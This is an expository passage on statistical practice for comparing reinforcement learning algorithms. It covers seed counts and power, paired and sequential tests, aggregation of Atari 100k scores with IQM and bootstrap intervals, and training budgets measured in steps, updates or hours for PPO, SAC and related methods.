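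The study's seed counts for SAC and TD3 also need a correction. For ε = 0.93, the formula gives about 18 runs per algorithm, but the study's text gives 10 to 15 for tests that compare means. The column labels in the underlying table appear to be swapped. The column labeled as the t-test shows zero power with two and three runs, which in all the other tables happens only for the Mann–Whitney test. With the labels corrected, the t-test and Welch's test reach 78% power with 15 runs and 84% with 20, in line with the formula. With five runs per algorithm, Welch's test would detect this fairly large difference only 30% of the time.

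Unlike Colas and colleagues, Patterson and colleagues advise using the bootstrap by default and switching to t-based intervals if the scores look normal. The number of runs explains most of this disagreement. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of DQN runs on a small navigation task failed badly. A sample of ten runs includes no such failures 60% of the time, and then both methods give misleading intervals. The bootstrap became accurate with about 20 runs.

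With three to ten runs, the better default is Welch's test together with a plot of every score. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when the scores may not be normally distributed. By the formula, a threshold of 0.01 requires about 50% more runs than 0.05 for the same power.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often train both algorithms with the same list of seeds. They can then subtract the two scores for each seed and test whether the average difference is zero. The variance of these differences is

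σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores on the same seed. If a seed that is good for one algorithm tends to be good for the other, ρ is positive and the differences vary less than they would between unrelated runs.

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from as many as 2n − 2 to n − 1, where n is the number of pairs. With three seeds, this raises the threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30, so the correlation ρ between paired scores has to exceed about 0.6 before the smaller standard error makes up for the higher threshold. With ten seeds, ρ only has to exceed about 0.14.

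Shared seeds don't guarantee a positive correlation, as an experiment with a method called VEP-RL shows. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They compared VEP-RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using three shared seeds and the average accuracy on 14 tests.

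| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 84.64 | 84.18 | 84.79 | 0.32 |
| VEP-RL | 87.88 | 87.88 | 87.29 | 0.34 |
| Difference | 3.24 | 3.70 | 2.50 | 0.61 |

If the runs were unrelated, the differences should have a standard deviation of about √(0.32² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.47. The actual value is 0.61, which implies a correlation of −0.7. Three pairs can easily produce such a correlation by chance, but there is no evidence here that pairing helped. The paired test gives t = 9.0 and p = 0.012, while Welch's test on the same scores gives t ≈ 11.7 and p ≈ 0.0003. The result is clear under both tests because the gap is more than nine times the seed-to-seed spread. In a closer case, a researcher should choose the test before seeing the scores, since picking the lower p-value afterward raises the false-positive rate.

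As is usual for language models, the seed sets only the order of the training data and the sampling of answers. The two models differ after the first update, so the same random numbers can produce different answers. DAPO also skips questions whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, so the two methods soon train on different batches. The seed therefore has little lasting effect common to both methods.

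Shared seeds help when they fix something that affects both algorithms in the same way throughout training. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a difficult starting state that holds back all later learning. Other examples would be a randomly generated maze that stays the same for the whole run, or a random subset of training problems.

### Adding runs until the difference is clear

A researcher who doesn't know the effect size might train five runs of each algorithm, test, and add five more if the result isn't significant. If every test uses the usual 5% threshold, this produces too many false positives, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Two equally spaced tests raise the false positive rate to about 8%, and five raise it to about 14%.

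Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop to allow repeated testing without this problem. The user chooses a batch size N, a maximum number of batches K and an overall error rate α. With two algorithms, the procedure works as follows:

1. Train each algorithm N times.
2. Add up all of each algorithm's scores so far and take the absolute difference between the two sums.
3. Shuffle the algorithm labels within each batch many times, and calculate the same difference for every shuffle.
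4. Set a boundary that only a fraction α/K of the shuffles reach, leaving out shuffles that would already have crossed an earlier boundary.
5. If the real difference is above the boundary, stop and report that the algorithms differ. Otherwise train another batch, up to K in total.

Each of the K tests has a false-positive probability of at most its share of α, so the probability of at least one false positive across all K tests is at most α.

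With N = 5, K = 6 and α = 0.05, the first test has an allowance of 0.05/6, or about 0.8%. Only the most extreme of the 126 possible splits qualifies, so AdaStop stops after the first batch only if all five runs of one algorithm beat all five of the other. With batches of three, it can never stop after the first batch, so it would need more runs in the PPO and SAC example.

Comparing more than two algorithms raises the chance of a false positive. Four algorithms make six pairs, and testing each pair at 5% can give up to a 30% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which controls false positives but reduces statistical power. AdaStop instead compares the largest observed gap among all pairs with the largest gap among all pairs in each shuffle. If the observed gap is above the boundary, AdaStop declares that pair different,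 removes it and repeats the check with the remaining pairs. When no other pair passes, the undecided pairs go on to the next batch. This procedure keeps the probability of any false positive across all pairs at or below α.

Mathieu and colleagues tried AdaStop on the 192 SAC and TD3 scores. With at most five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. A fixed-size Welch's test needs 15 to 20 runs for similar power. AdaStop saves the most runs when the gap between algorithms is large. In a comparison of four algorithms on HalfCheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from the other three.

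When two algorithms differ little or not at all, AdaStop usually runs to its limit. Comparing SAC and PPO on Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, it used all 30 runs of each algorithm without finding a difference. The two could still differ, although Mathieu and colleagues describe them as performing equally. By the formula, even a fixed test with 30 runs each has 80% power only for effect sizes above about 0.7.

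The error guarantee is exact when two algorithms have the same distribution of scores, but only approximate when they have the same mean and different distributions. In one simulation with equal means, the false-positive rate reached nearly 10% when one algorithm's distribution had two peaks. It reached 20% when a tenth of one algorithm's runs scored far above the rest. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting N × K, the maximum number of runs, to at least 30, though a comparison may use fewer. AdaStop also handles only one task at a time, and they leave collections of tasks such as the Atari games to future work.

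## Combining a few runs over many tasks

Most new algorithms are tested on many tasks. The Atari 100k benchmark, for example, consists of 26 games and allows 100,000 environment steps on each, or about two hours of play. To detect an effect size of 0.5 on each game separately, a researcher would need 63 runs per game, or 1,638 per algorithm, whereas three runs per game total only 78.

Three runs reveal little about any one game, but the average over all 26 can still be fairly precise. If one algorithm is ahead by the same effect size ε on each of M tasks, and the tasks have equal spreads, averaging shrinks the standard deviation of the gap by a factor of √M. The formula for the number of runs per task becomes

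n ≈ 15.7 / (M ε²).

With M = 26 and ε = 0.5, this gives 2.4, so three runs per game are enough for 80% power. That makes 78 runs across the 26 games, more than the 63 that a single game would need, and the conclusion applies only to the average over games. Real algorithms also gain on some tasks and lose on others, so the result depends on how the researcher scales, summarizes and weights the scores.

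### Putting scores on one scale

A game of Pong ends with a score between −21 and 21, while scores in other Atari games run into the thousands. Researchers therefore usually report human-normalized scores,

(agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" and "human" stand for the scores of a random policy and a human player on the same game. A random policy gets 0 and the human gets 1.

This scale gives a lot of influence to games where the human did only slightly better than random. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) averages the Atari 100k scores of four agents that learn a model of each game. The averages range from 0.014 on Seaquest to 6.35 on Boxing. Their mean over the 26 games is 1.10, slightly better than human, although the agents fell short of the human on 16 games. Boxing and Krull account for 41% of the total, and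 without them the mean would be 0.70.

Where no human score exists, researchers often divide each score by another algorithm's score on the same task, and their choice of algorithm can decide the winner. Suppose A scores 10 and 40 on two tasks and B scores 20 on both. Relative to A, B scores 2 and 0.5, which averages 1.25 against A's 1, so B wins. Relative to B, A scores 0.5 and 2, so A wins by the same margin. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using performance percentiles, which replace each score with the share of a reference algorithm's runs that scored no higher. No task can then contribute more than 1, but two scores above every reference run count the same, however far apart they are.

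### Mean, median and interquartile mean

In this invented comparison, two algorithms have two runs on each of four tasks, with scores already normalized.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Task 2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.8 |
| Task 4 | 4.0, 4.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Mean | 1.30 | 0.53 |
| Median of the task averages | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| IQM of all eight runs | 0.50 | 0.55 |

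A wins easily on the mean, almost entirely because of task 4. It also wins on the median, because B's failed runs pull down B's averages on tasks 2 and 3. The IQM drops the lowest two and highest two of the eight runs. For B, the lowest two are the failed runs, so B has the higher IQM.

Something similar happened in the experiments for *SUN* (2026), an exploration method. One version ranked second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM trimmed those seeds.

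Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) make the case for the IQM in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. A few very high scores affect the IQM less than they affect the mean, and the IQM needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision. An algorithm can also score zero on nearly half the tasks without lowering its median.

Lim and colleagues object that on Atari 100k the IQM removes entire games instead of outlier runs, because scores differ much more between games than between seeds. In their table of four-agent averages, the Seaquest score could rise fivefold without changing the IQM. They propose splitting the games into the 13 where earlier agents did best relative to humans and the 13 where they did worst, then taking the harmonic mean of the two groups' averages. This lowers the four-agent average from 1.10 to about 0.34. Their method makes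 weak games count, but the split depends on the choice of earlier agents.

Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM most useful across collections of environments, but warn against trimming away real failures. In one of their tasks, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, a failure that would matter to anyone choosing an algorithm for a single expensive run.

Two papers that both report an IQM may be measuring different things. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) takes the IQM of nine seeds within each task and then averages over tasks. This removes unusual seeds, but one task with very large scores can still dominate the average.

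### A hundred runs on each of 26 games

Agarwal and colleagues trained six algorithms 100 times on each game in Atari 100k, 15,600 runs in all, to find out how far published results on the benchmark depended on chance. The algorithms were DER, OTR, CURL, SPR and two versions of DrQ, all descendants of DQN designed to learn from little data. The researchers then drew small sets of runs at random from this pool to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs per game could have reported.

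The median score, which was the usual summary at the time, varied a lot from one small set of runs to another. OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better algorithm. The median was also biased with few runs, because chance changes which games land in the middle of the ranking, and these errors don't average out to zero. SPR's expected median differed by about 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over the better version of DrQ.

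CURL's reported gain over DER came from a difference in scoring. The published CURL scores used the highest evaluation during training, whereas the DER scores measured performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. Much of the improvement over DER reported for another method, SUNRISE, came from the same difference. SPR still led, although the exact size of a lead measured with few runs isn't reliable.

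"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also tests how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement, by comparing two sets of SPR runs after inflating the scores in one of them. When the median was used to summarize scores, detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this work with showing a false-positive rate above 50% at five runs per task, but the original contains no such figure. If a researcher picks the winning algorithm by score alone, a useless change will look beneficial about half the time, regardless of the number of runs.

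### Resampling, profiles and the probability of improvement

Since hundreds of runs per game are too expensive for most projects, Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing how uncertain a small experiment is. Their main tool is the stratified bootstrap, which resamples each task separately:

1. For each task, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, of the whole resampled collection.
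3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies this procedure to 56 Atari games with three runs each, using 50,000 resamples of the 168 scores.

In the 100-run data, the intervals were good from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The reason is easiest to see for the mean. The spread of n runs around their own average is on average smaller than the true spread, so the bootstrap's variance is on average only (n − 1)/n of the correct value. Pooling many tasks makes the variance estimate steadier, but neither pooling nor drawing more resamples removes this bias. If the average over tasks is roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 89% of the time with three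 runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Widening the interval by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), or 22% for three runs, would correct this for the mean.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For every threshold τ, it plots the fraction of runs that score above τ, averaged over tasks. In the invented example, all of A's runs but only 75% of B's score above 0.1, while 25% of A's and 50% of B's score above 0.7. The profiles cross, so the winner can depend on which summary statistic is used. If one algorithm's profile lies above the other's everywhere, its mean score is at least as high.

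The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B on a randomly chosen task. For each task, a researcher compares every run of A with every run of B, counts 1 for a win by A and ½ for a tie, and divides the total by the number of pairs, then averages the results over tasks. In the example, the values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the probability of improvement is 0.5 and the algorithms tie. This measure ignores the size of the wins, so an algorithm can score well by winning often by amounts too small to matter. It therefore works best alongside the IQM.

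None of these intervals includes uncertainty about the choice of tasks, because the stratified bootstrap keeps the same tasks in every resample. Resampling the tasks as well gives a wider interval, which is appropriate for claims about similar tasks outside the benchmark. For AI agents that operate computer applications, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) similarly argues that resampling only repeated attempts at the same scenario greatly understates the uncertainty. It proposes also resampling scenarios and configurations.

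### Weighting the tasks

If every task has equal weight, a game's influence on the overall score depends on how many variants of it the benchmark includes. A game with five variants counts five times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by averaging the modified versions of each game before combining games.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) propose a more general solution called Nash averaging. In Jordan and colleagues' adaptation, one imaginary player picks an algorithm to maximize the score, while an opponent picks the task and the reference algorithm to minimize it. The probabilities with which the opponent makes each choice at equilibrium become the weights. Copies of a task then share one weight, and an algorithm can't climb the ranking by excelling on a type of task that is overrepresented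 in the benchmark.

The drawback is that nearly all the weight can go to a few tasks. In one example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Nash averaging gave two tasks weights of 0.56 and 0.44 and the rest zero. The candidate that beat every other in head-to-head comparisons across tasks was ranked last. Such weights also undo much of the benefit of pooling, because the weighted average is only about as precise as an average over two tasks.

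### When bootstrap intervals fail

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap intervals using eight algorithms, including PPO and several older methods, on fourteen tasks such as Mountain Car and simple grid mazes. The tasks were small enough to run each of the 112 combinations about 334,000 times, and they treated the resulting distributions as the truth. From these they drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of six sizes between 10 and 1,000 runs per combination, and calculated an interval for every algorithm's average score. An experiment counted as a failure if any of the eight intervals missed the true value, which was supposed to happen at most 5% of the time.

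With equal weights, the intervals needed more than 100 runs to reach this target according to the main text, but 50 according to the plot's caption. The caption also lists 10 runs when the adversarial game set the weights of both tasks and baselines, and 100 when it set only the task weights. The intervals that were valid at 10 runs were too wide to separate the algorithms.

Even at 100 runs, the average interval was 0.150 wide with equal weights and 0.183 with adversarial ones, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Algorithms that differed clearly were easier to separate, and using more tasks helped. But when the leading algorithms were similar, identifying the best one took hundreds or thousands of runs per task.

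Earlier experiments by Jordan and colleagues (2020) show the same two problems separately. They compared four algorithms on nine tasks, using performance percentiles and adversarial weights.

| Runs per algorithm and task | Bootstrap failure rate | Pairs of algorithms separated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.2% | 37% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 83% |

The best possible result in the last column was about 83%, because two of the algorithms performed almost equally. With ten runs, the intervals failed about twice as often as they should have, but the larger problem was that they detected so few of the real differences.

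### Why the two lines of work disagree

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a few runs can be informative if papers report the uncertainty. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on the bootstrap with fewer than 100 runs per task. The two groups used different standards in their experiments.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Jordan and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | mainly IQM | mean |
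| Normalization | fixed human and random scores | mean scores of the competing algorithms |
| Task weights | equal | equal or adversarial |
| Coverage required | one algorithm at a time | all eight algorithms at once |
| Hyperparameters | fixed | random for each run |

The correction for multiple comparisons greatly affects how many runs are needed to separate algorithms. Jordan and colleagues divide the 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithms times the number of tasks. Each interval therefore has a nominal confidence level of 99.96% and, for normal data, is 1.8 times as wide as a 95% interval. They count two algorithms as different only if their intervals don't overlap. Together, these rules require a gap about 2.5 times as large as a single t-test at the 5% level does, and therefore roughly six times as many runs. Testing each of the 28 pairs of algorithms directly, with a correction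 for 28 comparisons, would require fewer runs.

But a strict correction should make failures rarer, so it can't fully explain why the intervals missed the truth. Jordan and colleagues found even more failures when they divided the error rate only by the number of algorithms. One likely cause is that a 99.96% interval depends on the far tails of the bootstrap distribution, where a small sample gives very little information. With 10,000 resamples, only about two lie beyond each end of the interval.

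The metric and normalization probably contribute too. Jordan and colleagues chose the mean to include bad runs, but small samples often miss rare failures. The IQM trims many such failures, so its intervals can be accurate but give little information about reliability. Normalizing by the mean scores of competing algorithms adds uncertainty because those means are estimates, while human and random scores are fixed numbers. If a competitor barely beats the minimum score, a small error in its mean can change the normalized scores a lot.

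Adversarial weights add uncertainty because they depend on the same noisy results. Drawing new hyperparameters for each run also widens the spread, and it means the experiment tests how well an algorithm works without tuning. Jordan and colleagues varied the weights, the normalization and the correction, but always used the mean and random hyperparameters, so their experiments don't show how much those two choices contribute.

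About ten runs per task and an interval for the difference in IQM are a reasonable standard for comparing two algorithms on a fixed benchmark with dozens of tasks. Ranking eight similar algorithms or detecting rare failures can take hundreds of runs. Neither line of work supports taking a 95% interval from three runs at face value.

### What recent papers do

The IQM with a stratified bootstrap has become routine. *CIG* (2026), which uses five seeds, calls it the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reports means with bootstrap intervals, using ten seeds for single-task experiments and five for multi-task ones.

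Intervals with similar names can differ considerably. *XQCfD* (2026) reports the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the bootstrap results, which is an 80% interval, about a third narrower than a 95% one. In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), the "95% bootstrapped" interval for each task is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With five normally distributed scores, such an interval would contain the true mean about 88% of the time.

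The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adjusting bootstrap intervals for multiple comparisons when a study compares many algorithms and benchmarks. A bootstrap can also test a difference directly, as *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for the gap in interquartile mean (IQM) between the best method and each competitor.

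An algorithm can do clearly better across a set of tasks without being shown to be better on each one. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces a method for continuing to train a policy that first learned from stored data. Over six tasks, the method's IQM success rate was 0.993 (interval 0.981 to 1.000), compared with 0.944 (interval 0.879 to 0.972) for the strongest baseline. The paper notes that this doesn't establish a significant difference on each task.

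On Atari 100k, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) introduces MeanQ-BBF, which extends an earlier algorithm, BBF. It beat the original BBF on 15 of the 26 games and an enlarged version of BBF on 19. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 11 would occur 56% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 19 to 7 about 3%. MeanQ-BBF's IQM was also 34% higher than the enlarged version's, so the evidence for an overall improvement is much stronger in that comparison, even though the enlarged version still won seven games.

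## Measuring the budget in steps, updates or hours

A performance gap too large to be chance can still come from unequal training. Two algorithms given the same budget in environment steps, gradient updates or hours usually differ in the other two.

The choice of unit matters most when researchers compare on-policy with off-policy methods. SAC usually needs fewer environment steps than PPO, but at standard settings it spends more time on each step. An equal budget of steps therefore tends to favor SAC, while an equal budget of hours can favor PPO if the simulator is fast.

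### The cost of a run

If a program alternates between collecting data and updating its networks, a run takes

time = N × (c + ρ × u),

where N is the number of environment steps, c the simulator time per step, ρ the update-to-data ratio and u the time per update. Here c includes the time to choose an action. With parallel environments, it is the time for one round divided by the number of environments. If 2,048 environments advance together in 41 milliseconds, c is 20 microseconds.

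Suppose PPO needs 20 million steps to reach a target score and SAC needs 2 million. PPO makes 0.16 updates per step, and each update takes 1 millisecond. SAC makes one update per step, and each takes 4 milliseconds because its networks and batches are larger. These update times are assumptions, and real ones vary a lot.

| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 20 million | 2 million |
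| Gradient updates | 3.1 million | 2 million |
| Time spent on updates | 0.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Total with a 20-microsecond simulator step | 1.0 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Total with a 10-millisecond simulator step | 56.4 hours | 7.8 hours |

PPO finishes first with the fast simulator, and SAC finishes first with the slow one. A physical robot that acts 100 times a second also takes 10 milliseconds per step, and nobody can speed it up.

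With subscript 1 for PPO and 2 for SAC, the two finish together when

c = (N₂ρ₂u₂ − N₁ρ₁u₁) / (N₁ − N₂).

SAC's updates take 4,875 seconds longer in total than PPO's, but PPO simulates 18 million more steps, so the two algorithms finish at the same time if each simulator step takes about 0.27 milliseconds. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed update times. If a SAC update took less than about 1.6 milliseconds, SAC would finish first with any simulator.

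In the invented comparison in the first section, PPO and SAC each trained for 100,000 steps. With the same timings as above and the fast simulator, a SAC run takes almost seven minutes and a PPO run 18 seconds, so PPO could have taken about 2.3 million steps in the time SAC needed. With the slow simulator, PPO could have taken only about 138,000 steps in that time, so a comparison at equal steps would be nearly the same as one at equal hours.

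The formula adds simulation time and update time because the program does one after the other. If separate processors simulate and update at the same time, the total is closer to the longer of the two.

### PPO with 2,048 environments, SAC with one

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 Control Suite tasks with six seeds each. PPO was often faster in hours, while SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned from fewer environment steps. PPO's time advantage was clearest on cheetah-run and finger-spin, a task in which a simulated finger has to spin an object. On finger-spin, PPO reached high returns in less time than SAC and TD-MPC2 but needed more steps than either.

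PPO collected its data from 2,048 parallel environments, whereas SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one. Hamed and colleagues chose these setups because they are common, and they acknowledge that parallel versions of the other algorithms might do better. Their simulator can advance thousands of environments at once on a graphics processor, so a run with a single environment leaves most of its capacity idle. The experiment therefore shows that a common PPO setup can beat a common SAC setup when measured by time, but not that PPO would still win if SAC also used 2,048 environments.

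The plots against steps show the mean, while the plots against time highlight each algorithm's best run out of six, which favors algorithms whose results vary widely between seeds. Hamed and colleagues calculated the hours by multiplying steps by an average time per step, which can leave out time spent on one-off tasks such as compiling the program.

### When off-policy methods also run in parallel

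Giving SAC parallel environments doesn't necessarily make it faster than PPO. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) adapted SAC for simulated legged robots and compared it with PPO on seven robots walking over rough terrain. Both algorithms used 8,192 environments and trained for about 157 million steps. SAC matched PPO's return on the five four-legged robots and exceeded it on the two humanoids, but it took longer to train.

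Since both algorithms took the same number of steps in the same simulator, most of the extra time must have come from the updates. For every 196,608 steps, SAC made 200 updates and PPO made 20. Each of SAC's networks also had about three times as many weights as PPO's. Sabatini and colleagues add that SAC has more losses to compute and needed a lower learning rate to stay stable. Their SAC needed about as many steps as PPO to learn, so it had no saving in steps to offset the extra time spent on updates.

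In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) compared three algorithms on a simulated sprinter whose policy controls 136 muscles. The off-policy methods, SAC and FastTD3 (a version of TD3 for parallel simulators), needed fewer steps than PPO. They also converged in about 12 hours, while PPO took up to 36 to 48. Their final policies ran about 100 meters in ten seconds, compared with about 60 for PPO.

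Most of the training time in the sprinting experiment went to the simulator, even though each step was fast. The simulator ran 1,000 times faster than real time and the policy acted 30 times per simulated second, so a step took about 33 microseconds. Steps in the worked example took a similar 20 microseconds, but they made up a tiny part of SAC's time because SAC made a 4-millisecond update after every step. In the sprinting experiment, TD3 made only 8 updates per 4,096 steps, so the updates would have taken longer than the simulation only if each one took more than 17 milliseconds.

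### FlashSAC and its timing protocol

FlashSAC is a version of SAC that also makes few updates and is designed to get more out of each one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*FlashSAC*, 2026) ran it with 1,024 parallel environments and made two updates per 1,024 steps, using larger networks and batches than usual. To keep training stable, they limited the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients.

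In one comparison, FlashSAC and PPO trained on 25 tasks in fast simulators, most of them with robots. FlashSAC trained for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, and PPO used about three times as much compute. FlashSAC did slightly better on 15 simpler tasks with grippers and four-legged robots. On the other ten, with robot hands and humanoids, it did much better and took less time. PPO used more steps and compute on these ten tasks, so FlashSAC could have had a larger budget only in updates, of which PPO made fewer.

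By the same figures, a PPO step used about three quarters as much compute as a FlashSAC step. With equal compute, PPO would have run for about 67 million steps instead of the 200 million it received.

For simulators that run one environment at a time, Kim and colleagues raised the update-to-data ratio from about 0.002 to 1. This makes sense partly because extra updates add relatively little to the total time when each step is slow to collect. When steps are quick to collect, gathering more of them can be a better use of the time. In Kim and colleagues' tests with parallel environments, a lower ratio made FlashSAC learn faster in wall-clock time.

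Kim and colleagues calculated training times with essentially the model above. They measured the simulator time for each environment. They measured the time for choosing actions and making updates on one representative task, reused that figure for all similar tasks, and added the two parts. All measurements used the same processor and graphics card. Calculating times this way keeps random slowdowns on a busy machine from affecting the comparison, and a reader with a different simulator can replace only the simulator time. The weakness is that update times vary somewhat with the number of observations and actions, though Kim and colleagues consider this difference negligible.

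FlashSAC also produced working policies for a physical Unitree G1 humanoid sooner than PPO did. For walking on flat ground, training in simulation took about 20 minutes with FlashSAC and 3 hours with PPO. For climbing stairs, it took about 4 hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 hours with PPO.

The main text describes the two algorithms' rewards as identical, but the appendix lists different weights for many of them. PPO received a penalty of 200 for falling, while FlashSAC had no such penalty and instead earned a small reward for staying up. The penalty for abrupt changes in action was 50 times as large for FlashSAC. Kim and colleagues explain that the two algorithms need different weights to work reliably on the real robot. Using separate weights is a reasonable way to build two good controllers, but some of the time saved may come from the difference in rewards.

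### Giving PPO more steps

Researchers often give PPO more steps than off-policy methods. Kim and colleagues gave it four times as many. In their study of how results vary between seeds, Tanaka and Mahmood gave it ten times as many as SAC. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of algorithms meant to keep working when conditions change after training. In its standard online experiments, SAC and its variants train for 1 million steps, and PPO and most of its variants train for 2 million.

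Chen and colleagues argue that PPO needs more steps than SAC to reach a similar stage of learning, and that the extra steps don't give it more computing time. In their measurements on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, using three seeds, PPO took 0.80 hours for 2 million steps and SAC took 1.60 hours for 1 million.

Those figures and the published settings make it possible to compare the two budgets in other units:

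| Unit | PPO's budget | SAC's budget | PPO steps needed for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Gradient updates | about 310,000 | 1 million | 6.4 million |
| Hours on Walker2d | 0.80 | 1.60 | about 4 million |

PPO gets twice as many steps as SAC, but half as much training time and less than a third as many updates. SAC could therefore score higher because it trained for longer, or PPO because it took more steps.

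The timings support the claim that PPO had no advantage in hours on this task, but the exact ratio is uncertain. PPO's time had a standard deviation of 0.29 hours across the three runs, and a shift of one standard deviation either way would put the equal-time budget between about 2.9 and 6.3 million steps. The ratio may also differ on the library's other tasks, such as a driving game in which both algorithms learn from images with larger networks.

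The argument about the stage of learning is harder to support. Chen and colleagues point to learning curves on which PPO makes meaningful progress during its extra steps. This shows that 1 million steps were too few for PPO, but not that 2 million are enough. To show that 2 million are enough, PPO's curves would have to flatten before the end, and so would SAC's.

A larger problem affects ATLA, which trains a PPO policy against an adversary that distorts its observations. ATLA's policy gets about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them, which makes the new results comparable with the old ones. But if ATLA scores higher than PPO, the extra 3 million steps could explain the difference. An additional PPO run of 5 million steps would test this.

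Chen and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their more advanced robot simulations. For the G1 humanoid, they gave every method about 147 million steps and counted the steps ATLA uses to train its adversary toward its total.

### Differences that remain in any unit

Two runs with equal steps can collect very different data. If 2,048 environments start together, each has taken 488 steps when the total reaches 1 million. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the data may include nothing from the second half of any episode. A single environment would have completed 1,000 episodes by then. Parallel environments provide more varied data at each moment, but with few environments, the effects of an update show up in the data after fewer total steps.

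The same number of updates can require very different amounts of computation because batch sizes vary. The last column of this table is the batch size times the update-to-data ratio.

| Setup | Updates per 1,000 steps | Batch size | Examples processed per new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard settings | 156 | 64 | 10 |
| SAC, standard settings | 1,000 | 256 | 256 |
| PPO, Sabatini and colleagues | 0.1 | 49,152 | 5 |
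| SAC, Sabatini and colleagues | 1 | 8,192 | 8 |
| TD3, Wang and colleagues | 2 | 8,192 | 16 |
| FlashSAC, parallel environments | 2 | 2,048 | 4 |
| FlashSAC, one environment | 1,000 | 512 | 512 |

In the legged-robot experiments, SAC made ten times as many updates as PPO but processed only about 1.7 times as many examples. Processing an example also takes more computation in a larger network. Iterations are even less comparable. In the sprinting experiment, one iteration of PPO used 24 times as many environment steps as one iteration of the off-policy methods.

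Hours include all of this work, but they also depend on the hardware and the code. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compares the running times of several algorithms on MuJoCo tasks. On the tasks without humanoids, PPO took an average of 932 seconds, TD3 11,572 and SAC 20,336 for the same fixed budget, so SAC took about 22 times as long as PPO. On Walker2d, Chen and colleagues found that SAC took only four times as long as PPO for the same number of steps. The two groups used different processors, graphics cards and implementations, and these measurements don't show how much each contributed to the gap between the ratios.

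The order of algorithms by running time can change between tasks, even on one machine. SAC took longer than TD3 on the tasks without humanoids but less time on the humanoid tasks (19,531 seconds against 29,114). At equal steps, SAC had the highest interquartile mean of the methods that Gao and colleagues compared on 12 control tasks. Readers could reasonably choose different algorithms from this experiment depending on whether they care about steps or hours.

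New hardware can also change how algorithms rank. A faster simulator mainly helps methods that take many steps, and a processor that speeds up large batches mainly helps methods that spend most of their time on updates. In the worked example with the 20-microsecond simulator, making SAC's updates four times as fast would cut its total to about 34 minutes. SAC would then finish before PPO if PPO's small updates didn't get faster.

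### Choosing a unit

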